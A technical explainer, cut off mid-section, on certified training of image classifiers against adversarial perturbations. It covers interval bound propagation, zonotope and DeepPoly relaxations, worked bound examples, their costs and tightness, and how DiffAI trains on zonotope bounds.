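# Certified training with zonotopes, and whether tighter abstractions produce more robust networks

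## What it means to train a network for provable robustness

Certified training fits a neural network so that a program can afterwards prove how the network behaves on whole regions of inputs, rather than just on individual test inputs. Most of the work concerns the robustness of image classifiers, meaning that a small change to an image should not change the predicted class. The methods rely on computed bounds on the network's outputs. Tighter bounds usually take more computation, and researchers have spent years studying whether training with them produces better networks.

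A classifier of this kind takes an input x, a list of pixel values, and returns one score, or logit, per class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Between input and output, the network alternates two kinds of layers. An affine layer computes Wx + b from a matrix of learned weights W and a vector of learned offsets b. A ReLU layer replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

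Ordinary training makes such networks accurate but leaves them vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make the network give a wrong answer. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 1.07% of the test images. An attack that could shift each pixel by at most a tenth of its range raised the error to 81.68%.

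### The specification and the min-max problem

A guarantee needs a precise statement of what may change. For an input x, the perturbation set B(x, ε) contains every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Geometrically it is a box centred on x. With ε = 2/255, every pixel on the usual 0-to-255 scale may move two steps up or down, all of them at once and independently. Write fᵢ(x) for the logit of class i and t for the correct class. The network is robust at x if

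fₜ(x′) − fᵢ(x′) > 0 for every class i ≠ t and every x′ in B(x, ε).

The condition names the correct class for a reason. A network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly stable, and useless.

Training works by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the correct logit fails to stand clear of the others. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on differences between logits:

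L(f(x), t) = ln(1 + Σ exp(fᵢ(x) − fₜ(x))), with the sum running over all i ≠ t.

Ordinary training minimises the average of this loss over the training images. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst point of the perturbation set in place of the image itself:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, t), of the maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x′), t).

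Here θ is all the weights and offsets. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging perturbation, and the outer minimisation adjusts θ to reduce the loss it causes. Computing the inner maximum exactly at every training step is infeasible for networks of useful size, so practical methods approximate it from below or above.

### Bounds from below and from above

Adversarial training approximates the maximum loss over the box from below. An attack searches the box for a point with high loss, and training then minimises the loss at that point. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back into the box. The loss at the point it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum, so making it small doesn't prove that the maximum is small. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably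 Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a picture of an eight and ε = 0.1. PGD ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search found an image in the same box that the network classified as a two.

Certified training, in its original form, approximates the maximum from above. Suppose some procedure returns, for each wrong class i, a number dᵢ with the guarantee that fᵢ(x′) − fₜ(x′) ≤ dᵢ everywhere in the box. Putting these numbers into the cross-entropy gives the robust cross-entropy loss:

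L_rob = ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)), again over all i ≠ t.

Larger logit differences always mean a larger loss, so L_rob is never below the true worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter proved this inequality for their own bounds and for any loss that is monotone in this sense and does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. If every dᵢ is negative, the network provably classifies the whole box correctly. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, trained on such a loss at ε = 0.1, misclassified 1.80% of clean test images. PGD raised the error to 4.11%, and the proof failed for 5.82% of the images, so the error rate under the best possible attack must lie between 4.11% and 5.82%.

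L_rob is an upper bound, so it can be high either because the network is vulnerable or because the bounds dᵢ are loose. Training reduces both, and weights that must keep a loose bound small have less freedom to fit the data. The resulting loss of accuracy is called over-regularisation. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give this as the reason many newer methods combine attacks with bounds. The combined loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so robustness has to be proved by a separate check after training.

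### Enclosing the outputs: abstract interpretation and intervals

The dᵢ can't be found by running the network on every allowed input, because there are infinitely many. Abstract interpretation, developed in the 1970s to analyse computer programs, replaces this infinite set with a simple shape that contains it. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for neural networks. It starts with a shape that contains all the allowed inputs. For each layer, a rule takes the current shape and returns a new one that contains everything the layer can produce from it. After the last layer, the program checks whether the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final shape. If it does, the network classifies every allowed input correctly.

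The family of shapes is the abstract domain, and the rule for a layer is its abstract transformer. A transformer is sound if its output shape contains every value the layer can produce from points in the input shape. The guarantee holds because chaining sound transformers gives a sound result. The final shape may still contain many points that no input reaches, and the fewer it contains, the tighter it is.

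Boxes are the simplest domain. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps just a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For an affine layer it is convenient to switch to the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2. The new values are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive, and the new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the bounds directly to max(0, l) and max(0, u). The cost, by the reckoning of Gowal and colleagues, is about that of two ordinary passes through the network.

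Singh and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The input is (0.3, 0.4), the correct class has logit o₀, and ε is 0.3.

| Value | Formula | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | input | 0 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | input | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| x₅ | ReLU(x₃) | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| x₆ | ReLU(x₄) | 0 | 0.5 |
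| o₀ | x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| o₁ | 2x₅ − x₆ − 1 | −1.3 | 1.6 |

For x₄, the centre is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the radius is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so its interval is [−0.7, 0.5]. The output bounds allow o₀ to be as low as 0.6 and o₁ as high as 1.6, so the proof fails even though the network is robust here. The intervals don't capture that o₀ and o₁ depend on the same hidden neurons, so they allow x₅ to be small for one output and large for the other, which is impossible.

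Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss of precision by folding in the last affine layer and bounding the difference o₀ − o₁ directly. In the example, the difference equals −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5, and its lower bound is −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2. This is positive, so the proof succeeds. The bound is also exact, because the input (0.6, 0.7) attains it. The cross-entropy is 0.37 at the unperturbed point and 0.60 at the true worst point, while the robust loss computed from two separate output intervals is 1.31. Over half of that 1.31 comes from bounding the outputs separately. Folding in the last layer does not help with dependencies that IBP drops earlier in a deep network. Zonotopes, which are shapes that record how neurons vary together, keep many of those dependencies.

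Intervals can be too loose to be useful on an arbitrary network, but training on them changes the network. Gowal and colleagues started with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss, then slowly raised ε and the weight on the robust loss. They compared the error rates that IBP could guarantee for the finished networks with those from a verifier that needs far more computation. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the rates were 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the other verifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255, and 55.88% and 49.98% at ε = 2/255. Except in the last case, training had produced networks for which intervals gave nearly as good a guarantee as the other verifier.

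### Exact verification and its cost

A bound can fail to prove robustness either because an adversarial example exists or because the bound is too loose. A verifier is called incomplete if it can stop without determining which is the case. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

Most complete verifiers today use branch-and-bound to handle unstable ReLUs, such as the one applied to x₄ above, whose input range includes both negative and positive values. Branch-and-bound picks one unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases. In the active case the neuron passes its input on unchanged, and in the inactive case it outputs zero. The neuron is linear in both cases, so the bounds tighten. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. A network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases, as Katz, Barrett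 and colleagues (2017) noted of the naive approach in *Reluplex*. Their solver postponed splits as long as possible, and proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

The exponential worst case is probably unavoidable. The problem is to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output of a specified kind, such as one where a wrong class scores highest. The network is robust if no such input exists. Katz and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the proof.

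The problem is in NP because, given the correct state of each ReLU (active or inactive), the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. It is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can encode 3SAT, the problem of whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses can be true. Each logical variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with parts a, b and c, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if one or more of them is 1. The sum of this expression over all clauses equals the number of clauses only when the whole formula is true. It is harder to make real-valued inputs behave like true and false, and the original proof had an error in this step. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is this hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. The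 number of combinations of ReLU states to try grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed.

### Accuracy measures and the usual tests

Papers on certified training mainly report standard accuracy and certified accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class under every perturbation within ε. Many papers also report adversarial accuracy, the share that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. The true robust accuracy lies between certified and adversarial accuracy.

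In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained the main methods under common conditions. Their results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show that standard, adversarial and certified accuracy can differ widely. Ordinary training reached 91.27% standard accuracy. Training against PGD gave 88.67% standard and 72.41% adversarial accuracy, but certified accuracy was about zero because the verifier ran out of time. It could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and many of them may well be robust. IBP training gave 67.49% standard, 56.10% adversarial and 55.99% certified accuracy, so almost all the images that withstood attack were also proved robust.

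Five settings recur throughout the literature:

- MNIST at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1
- CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255
- TinyImageNet, with 200 classes of small photographs, at ε = 1/255

The usual network is CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers. The version used by Mao and colleagues has over 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current commercial models. Comparisons also depend on tuning, because nearly every method has a setting that trades standard accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that reporting a single pair of accuracies per method can therefore mislead, and they compare whole trade-off curves.

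### The puzzle of loose bounds

A tighter bound brings L_rob closer to the real worst-case loss. Less of the training effort should then go into shrinking errors that exist only in the bound, and both standard and certified accuracy should rise. Experiments have mostly shown the opposite. Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on plain intervals (IBP) beat those trained on the much tighter bounds of Wong and co-workers in every setting they tried except CIFAR-10 at 2/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) still describes the loosest relaxations as training best, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the leading methods all build on IBP.

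Speed partly explains this. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data with IBP and two minutes with the tighter method, and they used the time saved to train larger networks and do more tuning. But speed cannot be the full explanation, since Singh and colleagues note that precise bounds fail to improve the trade-off even on networks small enough for those bounds to be practical. Balauca and colleagues call this pattern the "paradox of certified training". Either loose bounds somehow help a network, or the tight bounds tried so far have some other defect that harms training.

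## How a zonotope tracks a set of inputs through a network

Many of the tight bounds in those experiments come from zonotopes. Wong and Kolter's bounds did worse than intervals in most of the settings that Gowal and colleagues tried. These are also zonotope bounds, though derived differently, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists them as equivalent to DeepZ, the standard zonotope method for ReLU networks. A zonotope records how far each neuron's value can move, as an interval does, but also which sources of variation move it, so it shows when two neurons have to move together.

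### Centre, generators and shared noise

A zonotope writes the value of each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables:

x̂ = c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g_q e_q, where each eᵢ can be anything from −1 to 1.

The centre and the weights are known numbers, and only the eᵢ are unknown. Several neurons can use the same eᵢ, which records the dependence between them. For a layer of n neurons, the centres form a vector c and the weights form a matrix G with n rows and q columns. The zonotope is the set of all points c + Ge. Each column of G is a generator, a line segment along which the point can move. The set is convex and symmetric about c.

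Bounds for a single neuron are easy to read off. Its value is highest when every eᵢ takes the sign of its weight and lowest when every eᵢ takes the opposite sign, so

l = c − Σ|gᵢ| and u = c + Σ|gᵢ|.

Goubault and Putot (2008), in *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis*, use this pair as an illustration:

x = 20 − 4e₁ + 2e₃ + 3e₄
y = 10 − 2e₁ + e₂ − e₄

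The bounds are [11, 29] for x and [6, 14] for y. If the next step computes x − 2y, the intervals alone bound the result between −17 and 17. Subtracting twice the expression for y from the expression for x gives −2e₂ + 2e₃ + 5e₄, which lies between −9 and 9. The variable e₁ cancels because it moves x twice as far as y.

A box is a zonotope in which every coordinate has its own noise variable. The perturbation set B(x, ε) is a box, so the analysis starts from a zonotope that represents it exactly, with centre x and one generator of length ε per pixel.

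### Origins in numerical and program analysis

Expressions of this kind are affine forms, and calculating with them is called affine arithmetic, which began in numerical mathematics as a refinement of interval arithmetic. By 2005, control theorists were using zonotopes for reachability analysis, which computes every state an uncertain system can reach. Zonotopes suit this work because applying a linear map to a zonotope produces another zonotope, as does adding every point of one zonotope to every point of another. They also have compact descriptions in high dimensions.

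Goubault and Putot used affine forms to analyse computer programs, and an early version of their method ran in FLUCTUAT, an industrial tool for bounding numerical errors. Reachability analysis treats a zonotope purely as a region of space, but in program analysis the noise variables also tie each value back to the program's inputs. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) uses a small program to show why this matters. In the program, a function f returns x + 1 if x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise. The main program computes f(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, so the result is always 1 or −1.

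One zonotope for this program represents the input as e₁ and the output as e₁ + e₂. Subtracting the input from the output leaves e₂, which has bounds [−1, 1]. A second zonotope lies strictly inside the first, so it fits the possible pairs of input and output more closely. But its noise variables are new and have no link to e₁, so nothing cancels in the subtraction and the bounds widen to [−3, 3]. How useful a zonotope is in later steps therefore depends on which noise variables it shares as well as on how small it is.

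### Affine layers are exact

An affine layer maps the point c + Ge to W(c + Ge) + b, so the new centre is Wc + b and the new generator matrix is WG. This step is exact because every point of the new zonotope is the image of a point in the old one. A zonotope keeps the signs of the weights and takes absolute values only to compute bounds, so terms can cancel in later layers. IBP prevents this cancellation because it replaces the weights by their absolute values at every layer.

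The small network from the previous section, which Singh and colleagues also analyse with zonotopes, shows the difference. Its inputs become x₁ = 0.3 + 0.3e₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.3e₂, so the hidden values before the ReLUs are

x₃ = x₁ + x₂ = 0.7 + 0.3e₁ + 0.3e₂
x₄ = x₁ − x₂ = −0.1 + 0.3e₁ − 0.3e₂.

The bounds on x₃ and x₄, [0.1, 1.3] and [−0.7, 0.5], are the same as with IBP. But the IBP box contains the point where x₃ = 1.3 and x₄ = 0.5, which no input reaches. In the zonotope, x₃ equals 1.3 only if e₁ and e₂ are both 1, and then x₄ has to be −0.1.

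### The DeepZ rule for an unstable ReLU

A stable ReLU causes no loss either. If l ≥ 0, the neuron keeps its affine form, and if u ≤ 0, the form becomes zero. An unstable ReLU has l < 0 < u. Its graph is flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then follows the diagonal to (u, u), and no zonotope can represent this bend exactly.

An early verifier, AI², handled the bend in the ReLU function with a general-purpose operation that was slow and imprecise. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced it with DeepZ, a rule designed for ReLU. They looked for the band with the smallest area over [l, u] among those with two parallel edges of slope λ, where λ is between 0 and 1.

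The lower edge is the line y = λx, which touches the graph at the origin and is nowhere above it. The upper edge has to clear both ends of the graph, and which end limits it depends on the slope:

- For λ up to u/(u − l), the upper edge has to pass through (u, u). The area of the band is (1 − λ)u(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows.
- For larger λ, the upper edge has to pass through (l, 0). The area is −λl(u − l), which grows with λ.

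The smallest area is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), where the upper edge passes through both ends. The band is

λx ≤ y ≤ λx − λl,

and its area is −lu. To write it as an affine form, DeepZ takes the line through the middle of the band and adds a new noise variable for the distance to the edges:

ŷ = λx̂ + μ + μe_new, with μ = −λl/2 = −ul/(2(u − l)).

ŷ contains all the noise variables of x̂, with their weights multiplied by λ, and each unstable neuron adds one generator. The rule uses only the neuron's own affine form, so a computer can apply it to a whole layer in parallel. Singh, Gehr and colleagues also protected the rule against rounding errors by storing each weight as a tiny interval and rounding outwards.

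Smallest area is a reasonable criterion, but others are possible. Minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation and would require treating all the neurons together. Singh and colleagues add that no single rule is best. The intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope, so two valid rules generally cannot be combined into one that has the strengths of both.

In the small network, x₃ is stable and x₄ is not. For x₄ the slope is 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417, and

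x₆ = 0.104 + 0.125e₁ − 0.125e₂ + 0.146e₃.

The output difference o₀ − o₁ is then 1.008 − 0.05e₁ − 0.55e₂ + 0.292e₃. Its lowest value is 0.117, so the proof succeeds, but IBP with the last layer folded in gave the exact minimum, 0.2. The zonotope does worse because the lower edge of its band falls below zero for negative inputs. At the worst point x₄ is −0.1, and the band allows x₆ to be −0.042, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

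### One example for each domain

Suppose a network feeds an input x in [−1, 1] to two separate ReLU neurons, and the next layer subtracts their outputs to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The result is always 0, but IBP gives each neuron the interval [0, 1] and therefore gives the difference the interval [−1, 1].

For the zonotope, x is simply e₁. The slope λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, so the two neurons become

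y₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂
y₂ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃.

Subtraction removes the shared part and leaves 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], an interval half as wide as the box. The remaining error arises because each neuron has its own new noise variable, so the zonotope does not capture that both neurons make the same error.

If the output is a single ReLU, y₁, the zonotope bounds it by 0.25 ± 0.75, or [−0.5, 1], while IBP gives the exact range [0, 1]. Neither domain is tighter on every network. Zonotopes give tighter bounds where dependence between neurons matters, which is nearly everywhere in deep networks not trained for interval bounds.

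### Other slopes, and hybrid zonotopes

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, who introduced training on zonotope bounds in 2018, defined several other rules for the unstable ReLU. Two of them, zBox and zDiag, use the extreme slopes, 0 and 1. zBox uses slope 0 and replaces the output with a new interval [0, u], which excludes negative values but loses all dependence on x. zDiag uses slope 1 and bounds the output between x and x − l. This keeps the coefficients of the neuron's existing noise variables unchanged, but it widens the output range to [l, u − l], which is [−1, 2] for x in [−1, 1].

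A larger area means a looser approximation. For the neuron x₄ above, with bounds −0.7 and 0.5, the area is 0.60 with zBox, 0.84 with zDiag and 0.35 with DeepZ.

zSwitch picks between the two for each neuron, using zBox when the negative part of the interval is longer than the positive part and zDiag otherwise. It always gets the smaller of their two areas, but the bounds can jump when a small change in the weights tips a neuron from one rule to the other. zSmooth avoids the jump by blending zBox and zDiag in proportions that vary gradually with l and u.

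With all these rules, unstable neurons can add generators layer after layer. The hybrid zonotope prevents this growth. Mirman and co-workers took the idea from Goubault and Putot's 2008 paper, which adds one private error term to every affine form:

x̂ = c + g₁e₁ + … + g_q e_q + βk, where the variable k belongs to this neuron alone.

An affine layer multiplies the private terms by the absolute values of the weights, as IBP does with its radii. The variants hSwitch and hSmooth follow zSwitch and zSmooth but add the new error at each ReLU to β, so the number of generators never exceeds the number of input coordinates. But the errors from the ReLUs can no longer cancel, because if two later neurons both depend on the same ReLU, the hybrid treats its error as independent in each.

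hBox is the simplest hybrid. It handles affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly, and it gives each unstable ReLU the interval [0, u], as IBP does. On any given network its bounds are at least as tight as those of IBP, which Jovanović and colleagues prove. DeepZ offers no such guarantee, as the single ReLU shows.

### Tanh and sigmoid

The same construction works for smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. A band of slope λ has to contain the S-shaped curve between l and u. Singh, Gehr and colleagues require the bounds on the output to be exactly f(l) and f(u). The smallest band that meets this condition has slope min(f′(l), f′(u)). Its lower edge passes through the left end of the curve and its upper edge through the right end.

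Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, drop the condition on the output bounds. They use the slope of the chord,

m = (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l),

and then measure how far the curve departs from a line of that slope. The largest departures can occur only at l, at u, or where the curve's own slope equals m, so the program checks a handful of points. For tanh, the interior points are ±artanh(√(1 − m)). Koller and colleagues prove that the area of their band is never larger than that of the older one.

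Using the chord can make the band much thinner. For tanh on [−1, 1], the older band has slope 0.42 and height 0.68, while the chord gives slope 0.76 and height 0.16. As with the ReLU, however, following the input more closely widens the output interval, here slightly, from ±0.76 to ±0.84. For the ReLU itself, the chord has slope u/(u − l), so this method produces the same band as DeepZ.

### What the propagation costs

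IBP stores two numbers per neuron, while a zonotope stores a centre for each neuron and a coefficient for each pair of neuron and generator. The zonotope starts with one generator per input coordinate (784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10), and every unstable ReLU adds another. Each tanh or sigmoid neuron also adds one unless its lower and upper input bounds are equal (l = u).

The CIFAR-10 version of ConvBig, a network from the DeepZ paper, has 62,464 hidden neurons, 32,768 of them in the first layer. A full generator matrix for that layer has 32,768 × 3,072 entries, or about 100 million. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes about 400 megabytes of memory for a single image, before the first ReLU adds any generators. IBP needs 65,536 numbers for the same layer.

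Running time grows in the same way, because multiplying a matrix of q generators by the weights takes q times as long as multiplying one vector. Koller and colleagues give the running time of a full pass as O(n²qκ) for κ layers of at most n neurons, with q no larger than the number of inputs and neurons combined. This is polynomial, unlike the worst case of branch-and-bound, but q can reach tens of thousands.

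The radius ε also affects speed and precision, because a larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable. On the MNIST version of ConvBig, DeepZ took 5 seconds per image at ε = 0.1 and 17 seconds at ε = 0.3, while the share of images it could verify fell from 97% to 37%. The largest network it was tested on, with 88,500 hidden neurons, took 133 seconds per image at ε = 0.1. Singh, Gehr and colleagues ran these tests on CPUs. Using a GPU, Koller and colleagues took about half an hour in total to attempt proofs for all 10,000 MNIST test images on a six-layer convolutional network. They verified 96.4% of the images for their best MNIST network at ε = 0.1. Training repeats this computation for every image in every pass through the data, while verification does it only once per image.

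### DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP

DeepPoly, which is identical to CROWN, does not require the two edges to be parallel. It gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound in terms of the previous layer. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the same chord as in DeepZ. The lower bound is y ≥ 0 if −l ≥ u and y ≥ x otherwise, which gives the smaller triangle. The triangle's area is ½(u − l) · min(u, −l). This is at most the DeepZ area of −lu, and the two are equal only when u = −l.

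The method finds numerical bounds by backsubstitution. To bound o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 from above in the small network, it replaces x₅ and x₆ by their linear upper bounds in x₃ and x₄, then replaces those by x₁ and x₂:

o₀ ≤ x₃ + 0.417x₄ + 0.792 = 1.417x₁ + 0.583x₂ + 0.792.

It inserts the largest inputs, 0.6 and 0.7, only at this point, and gets 2.05, compared with 2.3 for IBP. DeepPoly finds the exact lower bound of 0.2 for the difference o₀ − o₁.

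Jovanović and colleagues write DeepZ as a pair of parallel linear bounds with backsubstitution, which gives the same results as carrying the generators forward.

Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly as often more precise than zonotopes in practice, though neither domain contains the other. They also describe star sets, which are zonotopes with extra linear constraints on the noise variables. Star sets can enclose a ReLU in the full triangle formed by the chord and both lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. Applied to the two tiny networks with x in [−1, 1], the four domains give:

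| Domain | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| True values | [0, 1] | 0 |
| Box | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| DeepZ | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| DeepPoly | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Star set | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

DeepPoly's bound in the last column is no tighter than the box's. It bounds one neuron from above by 0.5x + 0.5 and the other from below by 0, and since these lines have different slopes, the x does not cancel. The star set matches the best entry in each column, but it may have to solve two linear programs to bound each neuron.

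DeepPoly also requires a lot of computation, because each neuron needs its own backsubstitution, which takes time quadratic in the width of the widest layer and proportional to the depth. CROWN-IBP avoids most of this work by computing the bounds of all the hidden layers with IBP. Only the last layer gets a full backsubstitution, so a classifier with ten classes needs about ten of them instead of thousands. The result is less precise, because the linear bounds at each ReLU depend on l and u, and IBP gives looser values for both. Jovanović and colleagues call this relaxation CROWN-IBP (R) to distinguish it from a training method called CROWN-IBP that also mixes in the IBP loss.

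### Measuring tightness

Since most of these domains are not strictly ordered, comparing them takes a measurement. Jovanović and colleagues took one convolutional network with ordinary training on MNIST and certified it with each relaxation at increasing values of ε. Plotting the share of certified images against ε gives a curve that starts high and falls to zero. A tighter relaxation keeps certifying images at larger radii, so the area under its curve is larger. They use this area as their measure of tightness:

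| Relaxation | Treatment of an unstable ReLU | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | interval [0, u] | 0.73 |
| hBox | interval [0, u] | 1.76 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | chord above, 0 or x below, with l and u from IBP | 2.15 |
| DeepZ | parallel band of slope u/(u − l) | 3.00 |
| DeepPoly | chord above, 0 or x below | 3.36 |

IBP and hBox treat unstable ReLUs identically, but hBox's score is more than twice as high, entirely because it tracks dependence through affine layers and stable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP (R) and DeepPoly also share a ReLU rule, and their scores differ by 1.21 because CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP in the hidden layers. DeepZ's score is only 0.36 lower than DeepPoly's.

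Jovanović and colleagues note that the scores would differ for another architecture or training method. Certified training in particular changes them. Gowal and colleagues found that, after IBP training, intervals in most settings certify nearly as many images as a verifier that needs far more computation. The ranking therefore describes how the relaxations perform on a network that has not been trained with any of them, which is roughly the situation at the start of training.

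### Affine-image propagation

Bound propagation has become much tighter since DeepZ and DeepPoly. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, optimises the slopes of the lower bounds for each input instead of fixing them by a rule. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of looseness that can remain. Geometric loss arises when a method encloses the values before a ReLU layer in too large a shape. Functional loss arises when the linear bounds over that shape are not the best possible. By the paper's analysis, α-CROWN has no functional loss but can have a large geometric loss, because it builds its bounds over a box.

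The new method applies the affine map exactly to the enclosure of the previous layer's values and requires the linear bounds to hold only where the result overlaps the box. When the earlier enclosure is itself a box, its affine image is a zonotope, so this step is close to what zonotope propagation has always done in affine layers. The methods differ at the ReLUs, where DeepZ sets its band from the interval [l, u] of one neuron at a time, while the new method fits its bounds to the joint shape of the whole layer.

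The experiments limit the Euclidean length of the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. Boxes are especially loose here, since the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without special regularisation, the method raised verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier verifier. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, it verified 90.5% of the images, against 33% for its predecessor and none for α-CROWN. An attack left 98.5% of the images correctly classified, so a verifier could gain at most 8 more percentage points.

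Chiu and colleagues extend the theory to the pixel-by-pixel perturbations of certified training, but they report no experiments on these perturbations and no comparison with zonotopes. They used the method only on networks that were already trained. On the five unregularised networks, it took between 4 and 25 seconds per image even without branch-and-bound. At 25 seconds per image, one pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about two weeks.

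## How DiffAI trains a network on zonotope bounds

Every bound in a zonotope analysis is a function of the network's weights, so calculus gives the direction to move each weight to improve the final bounds. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, a system that trains networks this way. DiffAI encloses all the outputs in a box, a zonotope or a hybrid, and lowers the loss at the worst point of that shape.

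### One training step

For an image x with correct class t, a training step on zonotopes runs as follows:

1. Take the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel, cut it off at the ends of the pixel range, and store the result as a centre plus one generator per pixel.
2. At each affine layer, multiply the centre and every generator by W, and add b to the centre.
3. At each ReLU layer, read off l and u for every neuron and apply the chosen transformer.
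4. After the last layer, subtract the affine form of the correct logit from that of each other logit, and read off the upper bound dᵢ of each difference.
5. Compute a loss from the dᵢ.
6. Go back through all these operations with the chain rule to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, average over a batch of images, and update the weights.

Singh and colleagues describe the 2018 loss as the largest dᵢ, so only the wrong class with that value affects the gradient. *DiffAI v3*, a later version of the software by Mirman, Singh and colleagues, uses the robust cross-entropy loss by default, so every wrong class has some effect on the gradient. The whole analysis consists of operations in PyTorch, a library that computes the gradients automatically.

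### The slopes are part of the gradient

With DeepZ, the slope λ = u/(u − l) is not a fixed number. Both l and u depend on the weights of earlier layers, and λ changes with them:

∂λ/∂l = u/(u − l)² and ∂λ/∂u = −l/(u − l)².

Take the small network of the previous sections and give x₄ an offset b, currently 0, so that x₄ = x₁ − x₂ + b. Near b = 0, the zonotope's lower bound on o₀ − o₁ is

0.2 + 2λ(b − 0.1), with λ = (0.5 + b)/1.2.

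At b = 0 this gives 0.117, as before, and a robust cross-entropy loss of 0.64. The derivative of the bound with respect to b is 0.833 − 0.167 = 0.667, where the second term comes from the change in λ. Treating λ as a constant would give 0.833, which is a quarter too high. In a deeper network, each layer's l and u already contain the slopes of the layers before it, so λ becomes a ratio of expressions that contain ratios.

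The same example shows how a loose bound can misdirect training. At the true worst point, x₄ is negative, so its ReLU outputs zero and a small change in b has no effect. Training on the zonotope loss still increases b, because a larger b reduces the error of the band's lower edge. IBP with the last layer folded in correctly gives a zero gradient with respect to b in this case.

### Kinks and jumps

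The loss has kinks, where the derivative differs on the two sides. The absolute values |gᵢ| in the bounds have a kink wherever a coefficient crosses zero, and the largest dᵢ has one wherever two classes tie. At these points, PyTorch returns a derivative chosen by convention. Ordinary ReLU networks also have kinks and train without much trouble.

DeepZ adds another kind of kink, where an unstable ReLU becomes stable. As l rises to 0, λ goes to 1 and the band narrows to the line y = x, so the bounds change continuously. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the output bounds of both DeepZ and IBP are continuous in the weights. But ∂λ/∂l approaches 1/u on the unstable side and is 0 on the stable side, so if u is 0.01, the derivative drops from 100 to 0.

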